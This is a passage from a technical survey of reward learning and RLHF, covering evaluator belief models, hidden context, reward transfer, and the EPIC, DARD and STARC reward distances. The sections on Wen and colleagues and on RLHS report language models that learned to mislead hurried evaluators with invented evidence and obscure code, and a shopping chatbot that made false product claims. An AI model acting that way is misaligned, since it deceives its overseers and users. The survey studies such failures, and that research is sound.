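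Specifying B is also impossible at this scale, since it assigns a probability to every possible trajectory after every observation. People don't form such beliefs anyway. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces them with beliefs about features, high-level properties such as whether a proof is correct. Each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, and the return is their weighted sum. The judge applies the same weights to the strengths they infer from the observations.

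In an early experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Some evaluators rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. A learner that accounted for this mistake could credit grasping instead of the hand's position. Mistaken judgements can therefore be informative, as long as the learner has an accurate model of what the evaluator believed and can detect whether the hand really grasped the ball.

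Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the judge's feedback, together with the model, determines the return. This holds in particular if the feature strengths the judge believes in, taken over all observations, span every combination of features the environment allows. They then relax the requirement to know the judge's features exactly. The learner can use a substitute model and still recover the return if the substitute is complete and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback the true model allows.

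Covering plays the same role as realizability in the earlier sections, and it conflicts with completeness. A larger set of features is more likely to include whatever the judge cares about, but the feedback then has to determine more weights. Lang and Forré suggest building the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. This proposal is preliminary, supported by theorems and conceptual examples but not by experiments on language models.

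### Language models and evaluators with too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Evaluators then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

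For question answering, one training reward came from a model of human judgements on the same kind of task, and another came from a model of general preferences collected on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the human evaluators' judgements almost as strongly (0.59) as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

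| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J is the share of correct outputs and J_obs is the share that evaluators approve. Since approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, the equation for J_obs − J implies that evaluators approved more wrong outputs or rejected fewer correct ones. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that wrong outputs became more convincing. Deceptive inflation involves the same pattern,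 although the comparison here is with the model before training, not with an optimal policy.

Wen and colleagues rule out some other explanations. Evaluators spent at least as long on outputs from the trained models, and 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the models were trained. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to be responsible.

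The outputs also changed in ways that made errors easier for a hurried reader to miss. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, even though the evaluators wrote the tests after training ended.

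These evaluators had the whole passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and could run the programs, so no error was hidden from them as it is in the CUDA log. But they lacked the time to check everything. Lang and Forré's feature model covers this case because it allows the judge to be wrong about a fully visible trajectory. The experiment still matches the theory only loosely, because none of the training rewards came from the evaluators in the test, and the people who gave the task-specific judgements had no time limit. The policy learned to exploit weaknesses that the evaluators shared with the people or simple tests that supplied the training rewards.

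In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the judge lacks information about the future. A chatbot that can see the features of three products advises a shopper, who has to rely on it. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet their requirement, and between 0 and 1 for buying one that does, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available. When shoppers gave ratings straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, but neither did.

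Liang and colleagues changed what the judge sees instead of modelling the judge's belief. Their method simulates the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but not whether the product has the right features. With this "hindsight", utility and satisfaction rose together, and utility became positive. The argument holds even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, because such errors don't reward misleading claims.

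A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, provided the ratings for training, so the result doesn't show how much real customers' ratings would mislead a chatbot. A study with human participants did find that hindsight training improved both utility and satisfaction. The tasks suited the method because the simulator could check a purchase against a table of product features. Simulating the consequences of medical advice or a large software project would be much harder.

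### Information that the learner lacks

In the cases so far, the judge knows less than the learner. Often the learner also lacks information that affects the judge's choices, such as who made each comparison and which instructions they were following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that other information is worth 1 more than the grant information to the 80 per cent of users with high incomes, while the grant information is worth 20 more to the rest. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if all users pick what they prefer, 80 per cent of comparisons go against the grant, and a Bradley-Terry model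 learns to leave it out. The data would be the same if the grant information were worth only 2 more to low-income users, but leaving it out would then be better on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. This ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40 per cent in the order B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent, so the model scores B higher. Without C in the data, it would score A higher.

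The theorem assumes a separate score for each response and pairs chosen uniformly at random, so a neural reward model need not follow the Borda count exactly. But it can't recover average utility either, because the choices don't contain that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. On a real data set that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the spread of these distributions showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

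Anonymous pairwise comparisons can also hide the fact that annotators disagree. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Asking each person to rank all three would reveal the two groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such three-way preferences are necessary when annotators differ in ways the learner can't observe.

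Even a single judge's preferences can depend on a hidden internal state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models a judge whose frustration or confidence in the argument, for example, changes with each part of a text and affects the final rating. The reward then depends on the history, not just the current state and action. A learner can treat the entire history as the state, but in a table the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

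In the token-level MDP, the state already determines any internal state that depends only on the text. The theorems on identifying rewards therefore still apply, and the difficulty is learning from limited data. Kausik and colleagues show that feedback during the episode can help a great deal, using the example of a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit if all the previous digits were also right. With six digits and ten options for each, someone who hears every click needs at most 60 attempts at single digits, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try a million combinations. Their guarantees for more complex problems assume that both the reward and the function mapping histories to internal states are realizable. If a reader's mood depends on events outside the text, it remains hidden context.

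### Rewards that no observation reveals

In all of these cases, someone could in principle find out how good the outcome was, but *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which no one can. One action always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent knows these rewards but not which action leads to which state, and the two states always look the same. However much experience it has, it can do no better than an average reward of one half per step, whereas an agent that knew the environment would get 1.

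Kosoy avoids such cases by defining rewards through the observable consequences of a situation rather than labels for hidden states. For any continuous reward of this kind that values a lottery between two situations at their probability-weighted average, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see every ball but must weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. An experiment may take a lot of time or resources, or may destroy what it measures. Kosoy proves that in finite environments with visible states, the agent's average regret per step approaches zero as it gives more weight to the distant future, if the experiments take a bounded time on average. The regret bound increases with the time they take.

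Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment could expose wrong answers because groups of three to five readers, working without a time limit, had already established the correct ones. The researchers considered this process too expensive for large-scale training.

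## Using a learned reward in a different environment

An agent that will only work where the demonstrations took place can often just copy the demonstrator. A reward is more useful when the agent has to work somewhere else. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving demonstrations on a closed test track for a policy that has to drive on city streets. But the identification theorems compare rewards within a single environment, and two rewards with the same best policy in that environment can have different best policies in another.

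In the two-step example, using the log-policy as the reward explains a soft-optimal agent's behaviour perfectly. The rewards are −1.17 for going left, −0.37 for going right and 0 for leaving s1. If the way to s1 is then blocked, going right ends the episode and earns nothing. Going left still earns 1, so it is now the better choice, but the log-policy reward is higher for going right because that reward includes the value of reaching s1.

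Shaping of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) doesn't cause this error, because an agent receives the potential of s1 only if it arrives there. This shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the problem arises when the reward depends only on the state and action. The shaping term then has to use the next state that the action led to in the original environment.

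### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward that depends on the next state avoids this problem but permits successor-state redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can distort expected rewards without limit when the dynamics change. For any true reward and any old and new transition probabilities, one can pick any target expected reward for each state and action where the two sets of probabilities differ. Some redistribution of the true reward under the old probabilities then has exactly those expected values under the new ones.

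For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states, each with probability 0.5, and the true reward is 1 in both. Learned rewards of 11 and −9 have the same mean, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected learned reward is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 9 = 9, but the expected true reward is still 1.

The proof solves two linear equations for the rewards of the possible next states. One sets their average under the old probabilities, and the other sets their average under the new ones. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. In the example, rewards of 1 + d and 1 − d average 1 before the change and 1 + 0.8d after it, so the new average can be set to any value by choosing d.

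Smaller changes in the dynamics require more extreme rewards to produce the same error. If the new probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the average would be 1 + 0.02d, and an error of 8 would require rewards of 401 and −399. With rewards limited to between −10 and 10, the error could be at most 0.18. The theorem sets no such limit. It also describes all the rewards the data permit, without establishing which of them a learner will produce.

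Large errors in a learned reward don't always change behaviour. In a grid-world experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network's values closely matched the true reward in the training environment but differed greatly from it after the researchers added a second goal block. A policy trained on those inaccurate values still did well.

The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including demonstrations by optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts. Noisy comparisons avoid the problem. In the example, a judge who sees both outcomes would choose each half the time, whereas rewards of 11 and −9 predict that the judge would almost always choose the same one. Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward except for shaping, which is harmless at a fixed discount factor, and the rewards of transitions that the agent cannot reach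 in training. Those rewards matter if the new environment makes the transitions reachable. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

### Restricting the reward to states

If the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible. Shaping is still possible, though, and the blocked path example shows that shaping alone is enough to cause failure. The restriction also assumes that the true reward ignores the next state. A designer can always make this true by adding states to the task, but Skalse and colleagues warn that a learner may have no data about the added states.

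Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues' method, can restrict the reward further, to a function of the current state alone. Their main theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state and that all states in the environment are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, a state-only reward with the right soft-optimal policy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under any dynamics.

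In the proof, the two rewards differ by γE[f(s')] − f(s) for some function f. This difference can't depend on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for every action in a state. Fu and colleagues conclude that f is the same for all states that can follow a given state. The links between states then make f constant everywhere.

That step is valid if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, only the averages over next states have to agree, and the theorem can fail. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to the first with probability 0.75 and to the second with probability 0.25. The states are linked, but the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next, so a soft-optimal agent acts at random whatever the rewards of the states. A state-only reward and its negative therefore explain this behaviour equally well.

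Restricting the reward to depend only on the state worked well in experiments. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the policy it produced under new dynamics was only slightly better than random. Fu and colleagues also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. Training on the state-only reward gave a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact ant. But the restriction could lower performance when the environment stayed the same. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

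### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity without restricting the reward. Suppose a learner sees the soft-optimal agent both with the path to s1 open and with it blocked. With the path open, the agent prefers going right with log-odds of 0.8. With it blocked, the agent prefers going left with log-odds of 1. Therefore

r(right) + 0.9 r(s1) − r(left) = 0.8 and r(left) − r(right) = 1

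Adding the equations gives r(s1) = 2, the true value. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to the rewards for both going left and going right. It doesn't affect any choice because every episode starts with one of these two actions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) established when demonstrations from two environments determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment leaves a set of possible shaping terms, with one free number per state. The two environments are enough if these sets share only constants. Equivalently, a matrix with both sets side by side has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

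The condition assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy in both environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can hold and still be useless with finite data. Its example has two states, with a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. One training environment is the one above, in which actions make no difference. In the other, the probability of moving to the first state is 0.25, except that one action in the first state raises it to 0.25 + β.

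The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the expert avoids that action only 50.2 per cent of the time, and it would take about 200,000 observed choices to distinguish this from chance by two standard errors. With less data, the negative of the true reward may fit just as well. In a third environment, where the agent can stay in the second state, an agent maximising that negative reward leaves that state whenever it can. It earns an average discounted return of 5, compared with 9.5 for the best policy.

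Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping terms. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most proportional to

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

The constant can be very large because, for soft-optimal experts, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)α)), where R is the largest reward and α is the temperature. This factor is about 500 million when γ = 0.9 and R and α are both 1. The paper describes the bound as a worst case and leaves improving it to future work. It also proves that a reward from one environment transfers approximately to similar ones, for a bounded set of rewards that depend only on state and action.

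*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates, based on which is expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. In the main test, each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100, for sets of environments that all differed strongly from one another and for sets with mixed degrees of difference.

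| Method | All strongly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, a learned reward transferred worse than a policy that simply copied the expert's behaviour. The benefit of learning a reward came from training in a variety of environments.

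In a test with 100 mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which revealed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. With 20 demonstrations, the method did as well as visiting each maze in turn did with 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations can reduce only part of the loss in a new environment, and that the rest comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. All their experiments were tabular, and extending the method to neural networks remains future work.

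### Choosing one reward without more data

If data from other environments are unavailable, the learner must choose among the rewards that fit. Hao and colleagues use GenPQR's convention, which fixes the average reward in each state. In the original environment, the chosen values change the reward but not the behaviour, whereas in a new environment they can determine the behaviour. When the path is blocked, the agent should go left. It does so with the reward recovered earlier from the true values for going left and leaving s1, but it goes right with the reward recovered by setting both values to zero. Hao and colleagues estimate the reward and the new policy together. This makes the policy less sensitive to estimation errors from the first environment, but it can't correct a false assumption about the reward.

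*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead averages the rewards in the feasible set. The set is unbounded, so the paper averages over a bounded part of it, constructed to give every possible expert policy equal weight. For an optimal expert, the average, or centroid, is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a soft-optimal expert, it is the log-policy, up to scale and an added constant.

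The centroid therefore rewards repeating the expert's actions, even if they have different results in the new environment. When the path to s1 is blocked, the centroid makes the agent go right. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid in grid worlds where the new environment reversed the effect of every movement, so that "left" moved the agent right. Under the resulting policies, the agent still tried to repeat the expert's actions. This is correct if the expert valued the actions themselves and wrong if the expert valued where they led, but the demonstrations can't distinguish between these cases.

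A more cautious option is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but in their paper on centroids they object that it can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

### Training a new policy on the same reward

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. Preference-based methods usually train a policy alongside the reward and collect comparisons of that policy's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned reward and used it to train new policies from random starting weights. In HalfCheetah, they trained the original policy for between 1 and 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons each time. Training the original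 policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

The proposed explanation is a lack of coverage. A well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons provide little information about the poor behaviour a new policy starts with. The original policy went through that stage while the reward was still changing.

In a smaller environment with two rooms, the original policies stayed mostly in the rewarded room, and the reward networks sometimes gave wrongly high scores to places in the other room, so some new policies earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that both tasks are simple and the same remedies may not work at larger scale.

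*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated this kind of test on rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. The corrected rewards generally worked for new policies with different random seeds. Much longer training improved the result in a pandemic control simulation but worsened it in a glucose monitoring simulation.

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they reuse a published reward model. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Among reward models from the policy's own model family that were trained on similar prompts, those with the lowest benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. All those with decent scores produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which scored 60.3. Results were much worse when the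 reward model came from a different starting model or had learned from different prompts. A different starting model lowered results the most, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores then failed to improve the policy. The paper recommends copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of reusing the model.

### Text, tools and websites

The theorem on changed dynamics has no consequences for plain text generation. Transitions there are deterministic and never change, so the reward cannot be redistributed among alternative next states. Shaping is harmless for the same reason. The prompt does change, however, and a new prompt is a new starting state. Every text that follows it was unreachable from the old prompts, so its score depends on how the network generalises to new wording and topics.

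The dynamics can change for agents that use tools, browse websites or talk to users. Redistribution isn't a problem if a reward model learns from comparisons of complete transcripts, including the responses the agent received. It is more of a concern for scores that predict how well an action will turn out. Suppose a search tool finds the right answer 50 per cent of the time and the agent's memory is right 60 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict success gives searching 0.5 and answering from memory 0.6. If the tool improves to 90 per cent, these scores still rank memory higher.

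*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model of this predictive kind. The model learned to estimate the expected final score from each state, using data from a language-model agent that explored three environments (a shopping site, household tasks and science experiments). The labels therefore depend on how those environments respond and on how that agent continues. The table shows results in six other environments, where each reward model chose the best of five attempts by an agent without task-specific training. The implicit model used the log-ratio formula from DPO, and the untrained judge was a language model prompted to choose.

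| New environment | No reward model | Explicit model | Implicit model | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text games) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

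The explicit model helped in five of the six environments, most of all in the maze and in BabyAI, which resembles two of the training environments. The implicit model did no better on average than the untrained judge, so its training seems to have transferred little.

Policies can transfer less reliably than learned rewards. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment usually improved somewhat in others. One exception was a 7-billion-parameter agent whose score on a shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it was trained on BabyAI. Xia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a policy on one task made it worse at others, while fine-tuning a reward model on one task mostly helped with others.

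These tests change the task, the observations and the available actions at once, so they can't isolate the effect of changed dynamics. Choosing among five attempts is also an undemanding test of a reward model, because the agent never trains on the model's scores and so can't learn to exploit its errors.

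## Distances between rewards and the regret they bound

A learned reward never matches the true one exactly, even after allowing for shaping, redistribution and scale. The equivalence theorems don't cover approximate matches, which may be almost as good as the true reward or disastrous. A useful measure of distance would be small exactly when replacing the true reward with the learned one reduces true return only slightly.

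Plain numerical distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) fails this test. Suppose three responses have true rewards of (1, 0, −1). Learned rewards of (10, 0, −10) lead to the same choices, but their distance from the true rewards is 12.7. The rewards (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) are 0.03 apart, yet they rank the responses in opposite orders.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the training algorithm may have caused a poor result, and that a policy can do well even when the learned reward has errors that would matter in a different environment.

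### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The expectation is over an action A and two states S and S', all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s') and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effects of the potential of s' and of constant shifts.

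EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

For finite MDPs, Gleave and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the learned reward has a regret of at most

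16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

The coverage constant K must be large enough that neither the truly optimal policy nor the learned one ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sampling distribution. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions that is 40,000, and at γ = 0.9 the bound then multiplies the distance by 6.4 million times the size of the reward. A version for continuous spaces replaces K with an assumption that the reward varies smoothly.

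They tested EPIC distance in a simulated maze, using rewards learned in several ways. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random behaviour and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. It also gives the return, under the true reward, of new policies trained on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

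| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
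| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, those with a small distance tended to yield good policies, even in the altered maze. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards had done well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so the distance revealed a weakness that could not be seen from those returns.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat such measures. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so the distance estimated from it is smaller than for any learned reward, but a policy trained on Mirage goes straight to the spot. The mixture revealed the error because its trajectories often went round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

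### Avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC draws the state S and next state S' independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. This is deliberate, since such transitions might be possible in another environment. But a neural network isn't trained on them, so the rewards it assigns them can be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated the problem using a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. In a navigation task, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although policies trained on it performed at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which instead draws next states from a model of the environment,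 was 0.

EPIC and DARD also ranked learned rewards differently. In a simulated robot arm task, policies trained with a reward network fitted directly to rewards had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for a network fitted to comparisons. EPIC placed the second network slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the first), while DARD correctly placed it farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

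DARD assumes that the environment won't change between learning and use. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another variant for samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

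### STARC

DARD was introduced without a regret bound. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also shows that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, because two rewards that are zero on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance. The paper defines a family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, based on when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

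*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that, in a given finite environment, two rewards order all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. This condition is stricter than having the same optimal policies, because the rewards must also agree on how suboptimal policies rank against each other.

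The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for all transitions, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. The possible sets of weights form a solid shape with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Two weighted sums can rank every point of a solid shape identically only if, within its dimensions, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The part of the reward outside those dimensions consists of shaping and redistribution, and it adds the same amount to every policy's return. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward has 40,000 entries, but only 300 dimensions affect how it ranks policies.

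A STARC metric has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard member of its class under shaping and redistribution. One method is to fix any policy π, compute its value function V under the reward, and take E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')] − V(s). Shaping changes V in a way that cancels here, and the expectation removes redistribution. The result is the advantage of action a under π.
2. Divide the result by its size, for example the square root of the sum of squares, so that scale no longer matters.
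3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. Halving the ordinary distance gives a number between 0 and 1.

The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards order all policies identically. For the upper bound, suppose that training replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss of true return is at most

U × (true return of the best policy − true return of the worst) × (STARC distance)

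for some constant U that depends on the environment and the metric but not on the two rewards. Neither policy has to be optimal, so the bound also covers training that stops early.

The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant L. For any two rewards, there is some pair of policies where the second scores at least as high as the first under the learned reward, yet the loss from switching to it is at least L times the same product. A large distance therefore always means that some optimisation step could cause a substantial loss. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

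EPIC has no such lower bound, because redistribution can produce a positive EPIC distance between rewards that order policies identically in a fixed environment. EPIC's upper bound compares the loss with the size of the reward instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. If an agent can earn 1,000 or 1,001 at every step, always earning 1,000 is the worst possible result, but the loss is only about 0.1 per cent of the reward.

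Skalse and colleagues compared these measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that measured size the same way. Measuring size differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

STARC distances can be calculated exactly only in small environments. In a continuous robot-arm task, the researchers estimated one by sampling and left out the final halving, so the maximum was 2. A shaped version of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The four rewards they tested were still in the expected order, with the negative of the true reward furthest away at 1.71. They attribute the inflated values to noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute differences. Such an estimate can be used to rank rewards, but not to certify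 that one is close enough to the true reward for the regret bound to apply.

### The distance for one-step text generation

STARC becomes simple when a complete response counts as one action, because no later value enters the formula and V is the prompt's mean score under the fixed policy. The first step therefore subtracts from each score the mean score for that prompt:

c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, y')], where y' is a response drawn from the fixed policy

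The second step divides the results by their overall size. GRPO computes its advantages similarly, but it rescales each prompt separately, whereas STARC uses one factor for the whole table. A reward model whose scale varies from prompt to prompt is therefore at a positive distance from the true reward, even if it ranks the responses to every prompt perfectly.

The table shows distances from the true rewards 1, 0 and −1 for a single prompt, with a fixed policy that gives each response equally often.

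| Learned rewards | After subtracting the mean | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, −2 | 0 |
| 1, 0.9, −1 | 0.7, 0.6, −1.3 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0, 3 | −0.33, −1.33, 1.67 | 0.91 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The learned reward in the third row ranks the responses correctly, so its optimal policy has no regret. The distance is still positive because policies can mix responses. Under the learned reward, always giving the middle response is worth 0.9, the same as giving the best response 95 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise. Under the true reward, always giving the middle response is worth 0, while the mixture is worth 0.9. Training that moved from the mixture to the middle response would reduce the true value by 45 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies without lowering the learned reward.

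Two reward functions with a STARC distance of 0 can still lead RLHF to different policies, because STARC removes differences in scale, and scale affects the optimal policy when the KL penalty's weight β is fixed.

### One error among a million responses

The constant in the upper bound arises because the proof repeatedly switches between different ways of measuring the size of a reward. Any two of these measures agree up to a constant factor when the space has finitely many dimensions, so this step needs a finite table. The factor can grow with the size of the table.

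Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0. A learned reward is correct on all of them except one bad response, which it scores 2. After subtracting the mean, every true score is 0.5 or −0.5, and the list of scores has size 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500. The error changes one score by 2, so the two standardised lists are about 2/500 = 0.004 apart. Halving this gives a STARC distance of 0.002, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.999992.

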